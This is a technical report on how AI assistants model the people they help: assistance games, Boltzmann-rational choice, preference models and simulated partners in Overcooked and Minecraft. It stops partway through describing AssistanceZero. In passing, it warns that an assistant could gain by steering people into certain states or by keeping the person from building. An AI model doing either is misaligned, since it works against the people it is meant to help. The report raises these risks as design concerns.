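# Errors from simulating people as learning or Boltzmann-rational agents when an AI plans how to help them

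## How an assistant plans with a model of a person

In this report, an AI assistant is a system that takes its own actions to help a person get something done, such as fetching ingredients while they cook or placing blocks while they build. It usually hasn't been told exactly what the person wants, so it has to infer this from what they do. It also has to choose its help based partly on what they will do next. Both tasks need a human model, which is a rule that gives the probability of each human action, given the situation and the person's goal. Most research on assistance models the person either as someone who usually picks the better option but sometimes slips, or as an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Real people differ from both, and how much harm this does depends on where the human model enters the assistant's planning.

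The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as which cupboard is open and what is in the bowl. An action is a move that someone can make in a state, and it changes the state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function scores outcomes with numbers, and here it stands for what the person wants. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy over many attempts to increase the total reward. But a policy only describes behaviour, so one can write down a policy for a person without assuming that they learned it through reinforcement learning or that they are good at the task.

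### The assistance game

Researchers have treated help as a planning problem in which the person's goal is hidden since at least 2007, when Fern, Natarajan and colleagues published *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. In 2010, Fern and Tadepalli named such problems hidden-goal Markov decision processes in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical form of a step-by-step choice problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The long journal version of the 2007 paper, published under the same title (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), gives the full model. At the start of an episode, the person picks a goal from a finite list, and then the person and assistant take turns acting. The assistant sees the state and every human action but never the goal, and all rewards count from the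 person's point of view. The problem's definition includes the person's policy, which depends only on the current state and the goal and "need not be optimal in any sense".

Two years later Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player. Inverse reinforcement learning was already the name for reward inference, that is, working out a person's reward function from their behaviour. Their complaint was that plain reward inference casts the person as someone acting alone while a machine watches, which leaves out teaching, asking and showing. It also leaves open what the machine should do with its findings: a robot that learns from a person's mornings that they want coffee should not start wanting coffee itself. Their two-player version, which most researchers now call an assistance game, settles this by giving both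 players one reward function. It contains a goal parameter, written θ, that only the person knows at the start. Both players try to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t}\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^A_t; \theta)\right],$$

the expected total of the shared reward R over time, where s is the state, a^H and a^A are the human's and the assistant's actions, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The assistant scores well only by serving a θ it cannot see, so it has a reason to find out about θ and a reason to be careful until it has.

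Solving the whole game means finding the pair of policies, one for each player, that work best together. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik et al., 2018) describes this process for a cooking task. At every step, the solver picks an action for the robot and a complete rule for what the human should do given each recipe they might have in mind. The solution therefore includes instructions for the person, which real people have not seen.

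Most practical work takes an easier route and fixes the human policy in advance. The assistant policy that scores highest against one fixed human model is the best response to it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that finding a best response is a planning problem for a single agent. The reason is short. Once the human policy π_H is fixed, the person no longer decides anything, as far as the planner is concerned, and their behaviour becomes one more source of chance. If T gives the probability of the next state s′ after both have acted, then the assistant faces a world that moves according to

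$$P(s' \mid s, a^A, \theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^A).$$

The human model is now part of the transition dynamics, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which part of the state (here θ) is hidden. The planner does not separately represent the possibility that people behave differently from the model, so it relies on an error in π_H exactly as it would rely on an error about gravity.

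Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that an optimal assistant needs to keep only the current state and its belief about θ, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible goal. This greatly reduces what the assistant has to store, but the result holds only if the belief is computed from the correct human policy. If the human model is wrong, the belief is a faulty summary of the person's past behavior, and an assistant that keeps no other record of that behavior has lost the evidence that could have revealed the error.

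Even the single-agent problem is hard. Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the best help is PSPACE-complete even when the effect of every action is certain, and most computer scientists think no efficient method can solve such problems. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, still describe exact planning as intractable in general, though they solve a special class of games exactly. This difficulty is one reason assistance games saw little use for years. Lawrence Chan, who worked on them as a student, recalls in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that by 2022 the default in AI had become the much cruder method of training a reward model on human preferences, with no person acting alongside the machine. Laidlaw and colleagues then scaled assistance games from toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals to a Minecraft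 building task with more than 10^400, and their assistant reduced the number of actions that real players needed.

### Once round the loop

Fern and colleagues' kitchen game shows the planning loop at a size one can follow. A person has one of eight recipes to prepare, from ingredients on two shelves with doors, only one of which can be open at a time. The assistant can open doors, fetch, mix and heat. It may not pour, because pouring is irreversible. One turn goes like this:

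1. Observe. The person opens a shelf door, and the assistant records the state and the action.
2. Update the belief. The assistant multiplies the probability of each recipe by the probability that the human model gives to this action under that recipe, then rescales so that the results add up to 1.
3. Predict. For each thing it could do now, including nothing, the assistant draws a recipe at random according to its belief, and draws the person's next action from the human model for that recipe.
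4. Simulate. It continues the imagined episode for as many steps as it can afford, adds up the rewards, and repeats with fresh draws.
5. Act. It takes the action with the best average. In this game it may act several times in a row, and the turn passes back to the person only when it chooses to do nothing.

In practice they greatly shorten step 4. Their main shortcut scores each helpful action separately under every recipe, as though the goal were about to become known, then averages the scores, weighted by the assistant's current belief. An assistant that plans this way assigns no value to gathering information. When its belief is spread over many recipes, it tends to do nothing, which does no harm.

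Twelve computer science graduate students played the kitchen game, and two versions of the assistant cut their actions by 54% and 64% compared with the fewest they could have managed alone. In a second game, where the assistant opens doors for someone crossing a grid, planning further ahead raised the savings from about 54% to 62%. But that improvement came with simulated users, and the planner predicted their actions from the same policy that generated them. Fern and colleagues say the gain is unsurprising for this reason, since the test shows how much planning ahead helps when the model of the person is exactly right.

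The assistant uses its model of the person in two ways. In step 2, it interprets behaviour by inferring the person's goal from their actions. In steps 3 and 4, it predicts what the person will do next, especially in response to its own actions. Both uses rely on the same rule, so a single mistake can cause errors in both, but they are separable. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes an assistant that forms no belief about what people actually want but still needs a model of how they would act under each goal they might have.

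Assistants that learn their policies, instead of computing each move from scratch, also use the human model as a training partner. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant practised with a simulated person over many building episodes, which trained a neural network to guess the goal and predict the next human action. A tree search (a program that tries out branching sequences of moves) used both guesses to plan. The network learned the belief update of step 2 from the partner's behaviour instead of being given a formula for it, so any oddities in that behaviour also affected how it interpreted human actions. The assistant can also learn to handle only the situations that the partner gets it into.

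### Two meanings of an "RL human"

Papers on assistance often model the person "as a reinforcement learning agent", and they use the phrase for two quite different things.

Some researchers use reinforcement learning to create the simulated person before the assistant is introduced. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents to build Minecraft houses alone and then tried them out as human models. The policy of such an RL-trained stand-in no longer changes after training, so it will respond the same way the hundredth time the assistant ruins its work as it did the first. Fixing the policy has practical advantages. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) have the planner compute a human policy for every possible goal before it computes its own, so that the assistant does not have to learn while the human policy is changing.

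In the other usage, the person is still learning while the assistant helps. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies someone who does not yet know what they like and finds out by trying things. They may choose an option because it looked good last time, or because they have never tried it, so an assistant that takes every choice as a sign of settled preference will draw the wrong conclusions. One can still write this as a POMDP, but the hidden state now includes both the person's goal and what they have come to believe about it, so the assistant needs to form beliefs about the person's beliefs.

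A person may also know what they want but still need to learn how to coordinate with an assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this case over repeated rounds, in which what the person wants can change and both sides learn to coordinate. It proves that the pair can approach about 63% of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies, and that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The 63% guarantee applies to a person who follows a specified learning algorithm, so it still depends on a model of human behavior.

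### A reach for the kettle

The smallest example of an error in interpretation needs only two goals. Someone walks into the kitchen wanting either tea or coffee, and the assistant gives each a probability of 0.5. According to its human model, people reach for the kettle with probability 0.8 if they want tea and 0.3 if they want coffee. The person reaches for the kettle. Bayes' rule, which is step 2 of the loop, gives

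$$P(\text{tea} \mid \text{reach}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73.$$

But if this person reaches for the kettle out of habit whenever they enter the kitchen, whatever they are about to drink, then the true probability of a reach is the same under both goals. It cancels from the fraction, and the belief should have stayed at 0.5. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that in their own games, too, an action that is equally likely under two goals carries no information about which one the person has.

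Whether the difference between 0.73 and 0.5 matters depends on the actions available to the assistant. Suppose fetching the right tin saves the person one unit of effort and fetching the wrong one adds two. Fetching a tin then helps on average only if the assistant is more than two-thirds likely to pick the right one. At 0.73 it fetches the tea, expecting to save the person about 0.19 units. With this person, fetching the tea actually adds 0.5 units on average, so an assistant with a better human model would not have fetched it.

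Watching how often the person reaches for the kettle may not reveal the mistake. The assistant's human model gives a reach probability of 0.8 under one goal and 0.3 under the other, so on average it predicts a reach on 55% of visits. If the habit also fires on 55% of visits, the model predicts the frequency perfectly even though its interpretation of the reaches is worthless. Chan's retrospective describes the general difficulty. Any behaviour can be explained as a rationally pursued preference, as a pure bias that would appear whatever the person wanted, or as some mixture of the two, and the behaviour alone does not settle which explanation is right.

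In the kitchen, seeing which drink the person ends up making would settle the question. Fern and colleagues' assistant records the goal at the end of each episode and can count how often each action went with each goal, so with enough mornings its 0.8 and 0.3 would converge. This requires many repetitions and a goal that can eventually be observed. To make the assistant useful before the counts had built up, Fern and colleagues used the Boltzmann distribution to compute its initial probabilities, assuming that people are close to rational.

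## The Boltzmann-rational person

The Boltzmann distribution, which gave Fern and colleagues' kitchen assistant its first guesses about people, is still the standard human model in research on assistance and reward inference. It describes someone who takes an action more often the better it is for them, but who sometimes slips. The probability that a person with goal θ takes action a in state s is

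$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta)\big)}{\sum_{b} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,b;\theta)\big)}.$$

Q(s, a; θ) is the value of action a, the total reward the person can expect if they take a now and act well afterwards. The sum runs over every action b open to them, so the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers usually shorten this to P(a) ∝ exp(β·Q(s,a)). The rationality parameter β sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the probability that they pick the best action approaches 1.

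Suppose someone can fetch a bowl from a near cupboard, which is worth 1.0 to them, or from a far one, worth 0.8. With β = 5 the two weights are e^5 and e^4, so the person is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely to choose the near cupboard, and goes there about 73% of the time. They go there 55% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 20. Only the difference between the values matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Doubling both values has the same effect as doubling β, so we can't interpret a value of β without knowing the units of reward.

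### From choice theory to human feedback

The formula started in psychology, as a way to describe people who choose differently when they face the same options twice. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) cites an experiment in which 11 of 12 subjects did so. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a positive number, and that the probability of choosing an option is its number's share of the total. The ratio between two options' probabilities then stays the same whatever other options are available. If each number is the exponential of β times a value, Luce's rule becomes the Boltzmann formula. Later theorists derived the rule by assuming that a person adds a random disturbance to the value of each option and chooses the one with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent draws from a skewed distribution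 called the Gumbel, the choices follow Luce's rule exactly.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same exponential in a different way. They wanted to learn what taxi drivers care about from their routes. Many distributions over routes match the drivers' average mix of motorways, side streets and left turns. To assume as little as possible beyond that mix, they chose the matching distribution with maximum entropy, meaning the most spread out one. Under this distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. They tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh cab drivers. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route matched the driver's for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route.

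A model that applied the exponential to Q at each junction scored 77.3%. This junction-by-junction model can disagree with the whole-route model even when every route is equally good. Suppose there are three such routes, and two of them share their first road. The junction-by-junction model splits the probability evenly at each fork, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The whole-route model gives each route a third, which Ziebart and colleagues considered correct. Later work often reproduces the whole-route model one action at a time by replacing Q with a "soft" value, which is higher for states that leave more good options open.

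*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the Boltzmann rule to choices between two options. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They then fitted a reward function, assuming that the odds of preferring a clip grow exponentially with its total reward. With two options, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for turning paired comparisons into scores. It works like chess ratings, where a gap in points predicts how often one player beats the other. Developers of language models now use it to train on people's comparisons of answers. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because raters make some errors however obvious the better clip is, while the formula's error rate falls to zero as the gap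 in reward grows.

The rule also covers behaviour that doesn't look like a choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each piece of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, which is often implicit, and match every option to something the machine could do. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the act counts as preferring "stop here" to "carry on". The same method covers demonstrations, physical corrections and spoken instructions. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of feedback.

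### Why researchers like it

The model has one free parameter. Given a reward function, it predicts behaviour in a new kitchen without recordings of people there, which behaviour cloning cannot do.

The Boltzmann model also allows for mistakes, because it gives every action some probability under every goal. A slip therefore makes the person's true goal seem less likely only for a while. If the assistant instead assumed perfect choice, a single slip would reduce the probability of the true goal to zero, and no later evidence could restore it.

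The model also makes Bayesian updating easy. Suppose the near cupboard is better by 0.2 for baking, and the far one is better by 0.2 for making soup. With β = 5, each trip to the near cupboard multiplies the odds that the person is baking by about 2.7, and each trip to the far one divides them by the same factor.

Jeon and colleagues add a more principled argument. If all we know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best by ε on average, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that describes those choices without further assumptions. A larger ε gives a lower β.

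Human data also give the formula some support as a forecasting tool. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyses laboratory experiments in which people weighed prior odds against new evidence. A logit model, as economists call the same exponential formula, approximated the subjects' different decision rules well and forecast how their behaviour changed when the experimenters altered the design. But those rules were often biased. In one online experiment with 30 people, the analysis put 62% in a group that gave too much weight to the prior odds and 38% in a group that gave too much weight to the new data, leaving nobody who reasoned correctly apart from noise. An assistant usually assumes exponential noise around the correct values, but these results support only the weaker assumption of exponential noise around whatever the person mistakenly believes.

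### Ten trips to the wrong cupboard

The model assigns a probability of 27% to a trip to the far cupboard, the worse option in the first example. It treats every trip as a separate draw, so ten such trips in a row have a probability of 0.269^10, or about two in a million. Yet a person who always goes to the far cupboard will produce this sequence every time. Lowering β doesn't solve the problem, so the model is misspecified in the strict sense. Even a completely random chooser would make the same ten trips only once in 1,024 attempts, and no positive β makes the worse option the more likely one.

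Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, though B is the best of three routes. A Boltzmann model with a known goal still predicts B on the fifth day, as confidently as on the first, because it treats each action as independent of earlier ones given the state and goal. If the goal is unknown, the model can account for the unexpected choices only by changing its estimate of the goal. For example, if a baker always goes to the far cupboard, an assistant that started with even odds between baking and soup will, after ten trips, put the odds at about 22,000 to 1 that the baker is making soup.

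People's judgements of AI-generated videos hint that some apparent noise is really consistent differences between people. In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, seven people compared pairs of videos and agreed with one another 66.9% of the time on average. One of them judged all 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer 89.7% of the time. If everyone shared one set of values and one β, and each judgement had independent noise, people would disagree with themselves as often as with others. Only one person took the repeat test, and they may have remembered some answers. The difference may also reflect taste rather than error. Still, treating disagreement between people as random slips is likely to discard information about each of them.

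Preference models for language models make a similar assumption. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Bradley–Terry model assumes, among other things, that comparisons are independent of each other and don't depend on who is judging, and real data often violate its assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that when annotators' preferences differ, no finite set of pairwise choices can identify the mix of preferences among them, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. It also points out that people's preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A. No reward function can reproduce that, because it would need to score A above itself.

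### Randomness over whole policies

Laidlaw and Dragan's remedy is to draw the randomness once. In their Boltzmann policy distribution, the person picks a complete policy π at the start and then follows it:

$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, J(\pi)\big),$$

where J(π) is the total discounted reward that the policy earns on average. To see the difference, take the ten cupboard trips without discounting, and allow only two policies. Always going to the near cupboard earns 10, and always going to the far one earns 8. With β = 0.5 (β now multiplies a total over ten trips, so it has to be smaller), the near-cupboard policy gets 73% and the far-cupboard policy 27%. Ten far trips in a row now have a probability of 27%. After the first one, the model predicts the other nine with certainty. The real distribution covers every possible policy, including ones that mix the two cupboards, so it grows confident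 more gradually.

An assistant with this human model has to track the current state, its belief about the goal, and its belief about which policy the person drew.

Nobody can list all the policies for a realistic task, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximated the distribution with a neural network. The network takes the state and a string of random numbers and outputs action probabilities, so each string stands for one policy. They used reinforcement learning to push these policies towards high reward and a second network to keep them varied. They also weighted the distribution from the outset towards policies that rarely randomise, reasoning that people are consistent. They then sampled 50,000 policies, recorded play from each, and trained a sequence model to predict the next action from everything that came before. The procedure requires the person's reward function but no recordings of people.

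They tested it on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup, in three kitchen layouts. At each moment in an episode of about three minutes, a model had to predict a player's next action. Predictions were scored by cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving low probability to what the person did. The Boltzmann-rational model did no better than random guessing in any layout, while the policy distribution did nearly as well as a behaviour-cloning model trained on many other human recordings.

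The comparison makes the new model look slightly better than it is. Most recorded actions in Overcooked are "stay", which does nothing, so a model can score well by predicting that people will stand still. Laidlaw and Dragan found that, for this reason, a version with no information about the reward seemed to do about as well as behaviour cloning. When they left out the stay actions, the reward-free version did badly and the Boltzmann model improved, but the policy distribution still beat both. Its single best guess was slightly less accurate than behaviour cloning's.

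Laidlaw and Dragan also trained an assistant policy as a best response to each human model. Assistants trained with the policy distribution consistently did better than those trained with the Boltzmann model. However, they were helping a behaviour-cloned simulation of a person, so this part of the study is not evidence about helping real people. Surprisingly, assistants that could remember the partner's earlier actions did about as well as those that could not, even though the policy distribution's advantage in prediction comes from using past actions. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that policies with memory are harder to train. They also expect that better prediction of people will lead to better conclusions about people's goals, but they did not test reward inference.

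### Near-duplicate options

The second structural fault comes from Luce's rule, and the economist Gérard Debreu pointed it out in 1960. In a version from Gul and colleagues, a traveller choosing between one bus and a train takes the bus 60% of the time. If there are instead three buses that differ only in colour, a traveller who doesn't care about colour should still take the train 40% of the time. But Luce's rule gives each of the three buses the weight the single bus had, so the train's share falls to 0.4/(3 × 0.6 + 0.4), about 18%. Gul and colleagues propose an alternative, the attribute rule, in which the person first chooses an attribute, such as being a bus, and then chooses among the options that have it.

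Paths through a room are full of near-duplicates, since anyone can shift a path by a centimetre. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, adapted the attribute rule to this setting. Their LESS model (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections) divides each path's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp\big(R(\xi)\big)}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}.$$

Here ξ is a path, R(ξ) is its reward multiplied by β, and s(ξ, ξ′) measures how similar ξ is to another path ξ′. If one path goes left of an obstacle and three nearly identical paths go right, and all four are equally good, the Boltzmann model predicts that the person will go left 25% of the time, while LESS predicts about 50%.

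Bobu and colleagues tested this online. In a control group, which saw one good path on each side, 47.5% chose left. A second group of 37 people saw the same left path and three similar ones on the right, and 41% chose left. Based on the control group's preferences, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would choose left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The data differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With 37 people, this is good evidence against the Boltzmann prediction and weaker evidence for LESS. Neither model predicted the group's mild preference for one of the right-hand paths.

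LESS also changes which prediction makes sense at the taxi drivers' fork. If the two routes that share a first road are one option with small variations, then 50% is the sensible prediction for the lone route, and the whole-route model is wrong. The Pittsburgh data favoured the whole-route model overall, so the better treatment probably depends on whether people see the variants as separate options. An assistant's designer has to decide whether to count them separately when dividing the world into actions, and an arbitrary decision can alter the predictions.

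The same fault affects reward inference. The Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many other good paths and too much from an unusual one. In a further study, twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a mug. Programs cannot consider every possible arm movement, so they compare the demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS reached more consistent conclusions than the Boltzmann model across different samples of up to 100 alternatives, but this advantage disappeared at 300. When Bobu and colleagues pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent at the smallest sample size. The study could not show which model was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true reward functions. LESS also needs a designer to specify which features make two paths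 similar.

### Choosing β

Many papers leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or choose a convenient constant. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether this matters. They estimate β by giving a person a known reward function, asking for demonstrations or comparisons that serve it, and fitting β to the answers. In simulated grid worlds, they inferred rewards nearly as well with the fitted β as with the true one, and much better than with β = 1 when the simulated person was very noisy.

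Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. In the cupboard example, where the true β is 5, an assistant that assumes 20 changes the odds by a factor of 55 after each trip instead of 2.7, so it treats a slip as near proof. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing low when in doubt. A low guess can also cause problems, though, if the assistant chooses what to ask. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons and very poor at demonstrations. The default β = 1 was too low for the comparisons, and an assistant that used it to choose its questions learned less.

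Fitting β also helped with some people who were not Boltzmann-rational. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who judged an experience by its most intense moment, or who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The fitted β reduced errors in the first two cases but not the third. Even where it helped, a method given the exact bias often did far better. With extreme short-sightedness, the formula could fit the behaviour closely and still not reveal the goal, because every candidate reward function fitted about equally well. The kettle habit raised the same problem, which is why robustness theorems for the model deal directly with the inferred goals. The results were similar in a study of seven real users, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons,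 which people answered almost perfectly.

Others let β vary more finely. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gives each annotator their own value, from 0 for someone who labels at random to 1 for the ideal, as a measure of how committed they are to the work. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering β for individual comparisons in which a cognitive bias is likely to distort the answer. β can also vary by state, though this can give an assistant a reason to steer people towards particular states. All these adjustments change how much weight a choice gets, but the choice still counts as evidence for the option chosen. If a bias makes people prefer the worse answer most of the time, a low β limits the damage, but the model still gradually learns that the worse answer is better.

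Another approach is to keep the preference model the algorithm assumes and get people to give preferences that match it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested three ways of doing this. The first showed people information computed from the true reward function, which a real project would not have. The second trained them to follow a chosen preference model, and the third changed the question they were asked. Changing the question moved people's answers towards the assumed model, but the effect was statistically significant only for some combinations of model and setting.

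## Simulated people trained by reinforcement learning

To use the Boltzmann formula, an assistant needs the value of every action the person could take. A programmed planner can provide these values in a small household task. For example, the simulated person in *MindZero* (2026) follows shortest paths and picks actions by the Boltzmann formula with β = 100. During evaluation, it also takes a random action 15% of the time. Larger tasks have too many situations for such a planner, so researchers often simulate the person with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. They give the agent the goal the person would have, train it until it does the task well, and freeze it before they train the assistant.

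Training a simulated person by reinforcement learning requires no recordings of people, but it still assumes that people mostly do whatever earns the most reward. Training algorithms often add an entropy bonus, which keeps the agent's choice of actions somewhat random, and Laidlaw and colleagues treat a policy trained this way as an approximation of a Boltzmann-rational person. If a task has several equally good solutions, the agent may arbitrarily settle on one, and an assistant that practises only with this agent never encounters the others.

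### Cooks trained with copies of themselves

In the extreme case, the simulated person is a copy of the assistant. Researchers call this self-play, and by 2019 it had produced programs that could compete with human experts at Go and several video games. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues tested whether self-play also works for cooperation.

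They had reason to doubt it, because assuming that the other player is perfect is dangerous when both players share the reward. In a contest, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent can only gain from the opponent's mistakes. In their small example, it expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human slips. When the reward is shared, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8 points, which depends on the partner's next move. If the partner slips, they both get 1, the worst result in the game.

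Their test was a research version of Overcooked, the soup-making game in which Laidlaw and Dragan later tried their policy distribution. Each soup requires three onions, 20 timesteps of cooking, a dish and a delivery, and earns both cooks 20 points. Neither cook has a hidden goal, so the game tests how well an agent predicts and coordinates with its partner rather than how well it infers rewards.

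Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in half and trained a behaviour-cloning model on each half, using one model as a training partner and the other, the "proxy human", as the test partner. They then compared three kinds of agent: one trained by self-play, one trained within a population of other learning agents, and one trained with the cloned training partner.

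The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with agents of their own type. With the proxy human, they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated people, while the agent trained with the cloned partner did much better. Carroll and colleagues then paired each of 60 people with one type of agent for all five kitchens. The clone-trained agent outscored the other two in three kitchens and roughly equalled the better of them in the remaining two. Agent type had a significant overall effect on reward (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), and the clone-trained agent beat both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01).

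The games suggested why the self-play agent did worse. In one kitchen it used only the top pot, and it waited for the person to deliver soup from there while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen it would go only one way round and kept bumping into people until they gave way. The gap between the agents was smaller with real people than with the proxy human. Carroll and colleagues guess that people worked out the agent's quirks and adjusted to them. A cloned model cannot do that, so tests with simulated people may overstate how badly a rigid agent does.

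In the same study, a planner that computed near-optimal moves against a given human model did well when it had the exact model of its partner. But it got stuck in loops when it planned with one cloned model and played with the other, although both models came from the same pool of recordings. A fairly accurate human model can therefore still lead to failure if the assistant relies on its details.

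### Accurate partners or varied ones

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. A cloned model behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent trained with it encounters a wider range of situations. The trained agent may have benefited from this variety rather than from the model's resemblance to people. The researchers thought this unlikely, but later studies have made it more plausible.

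Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting weights. They saved each agent untrained, at half its final score, and fully trained, so the pool included beginners and experts. They then froze the pool and trained a new agent to cooperate with all of it. With a proxy human, the new agent and its partner delivered 10.6 soups per episode. Without the less-trained versions in the pool, deliveries fell to 4.7 with the proxy, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that acted at random. The agent also outscored one trained with a cloned human, both with the proxy and in a study with 114 real people, who preferred it as a partner. Because the new agent cannot rely on any one partner's conventions, it has to adjust to whoever it is playing with, so no single member of the pool needs to be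 a good human model.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, expanded an agent's training to include situations that unfamiliar partners might create. They concluded that failures in Overcooked come largely from unfamiliar situations, and that deeper problems of coordination play a smaller part. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) likewise found that plain self-play can produce agents that cooperate with people if training covers many kitchens. These results weaken the lesson people drew from the 2019 study. The self-play agents did fail with people, but a lack of human data was probably only part of the reason.

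Varying the partners still helps. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a pool of simulated partners across many Overcooked kitchens, froze them at several skill levels, and then trained an agent with them, also across many kitchens. In a simpler game, where two players must meet on the same square, self-play across many layouts scored about half as much as this method when both the partner and the layout were new. In Overcooked, 73 people played with agents from six training methods, and the new method scored highest in both test kitchens. Zhang and colleagues could also roughly estimate the partner's skill from the agent's internal state, and the estimate loosely tracked how much Overcooked experience people reported. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports good coordination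 with 40 people after training with a range of deliberately suboptimal partners.

A pool of simulated partners prepares an assistant only for the kinds of variety it contains. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) tested Overcooked agents in situations where the right move is obvious, such as when a partner has stopped moving because they are away from the keyboard. None of the agents they had trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%, and average reward gave little indication of which ones would fail. Differences in preferences can be a bigger problem than differences in skill. *Assistax* (2025), a benchmark for robots that physically assist people, simulates the person with humanoids trained by reinforcement learning. When its developers trained a robot with the five humanoids that cared most about speed and tested it with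 625 unseen ones, performance dropped markedly, almost entirely because the robot adapted poorly to new preferences. The drop was much smaller when they chose the training humanoids evenly from the whole population.

### Building a house the assistant cannot see

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game tests both uses of the human model, because the assistant has to infer the person's goal and coordinate with them. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each empty or filled with one of nine kinds of block. Each player can wait, move, place a block or break one. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are unavailable at any given moment. Only the person sees the target house. Both players gain a point when a block action brings the grid closer to the target and lose one when it takes the grid further away. Some help, such as digging the foundation, requires little knowledge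 of the house, while helping with the final decorations requires a lot.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants with a cloned human model and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The basic version built none of the house, and the best of many variants built 7%. An assistant that knows nothing about the house places mostly wrong blocks at first, so it learns to stop building before it learns to guess well. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the assistant could then gain by keeping the person from building.

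Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing from acting. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. The network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take next
- an estimate of the reward still to come
- a probability for each kind of block at each position in the finished house
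- a probability for each action the person could take next.

To choose a move, the program runs many short simulations. In each one, it picks an assistant action that has done well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried. It then draws a human action from the network's prediction and works out the resulting grid. Since it doesn't know the house, it averages the reward over its current guesses:

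$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^A) = \sum_\theta \hat p(\theta \mid h')\, R(s, a^H, a^A; \theta).$$

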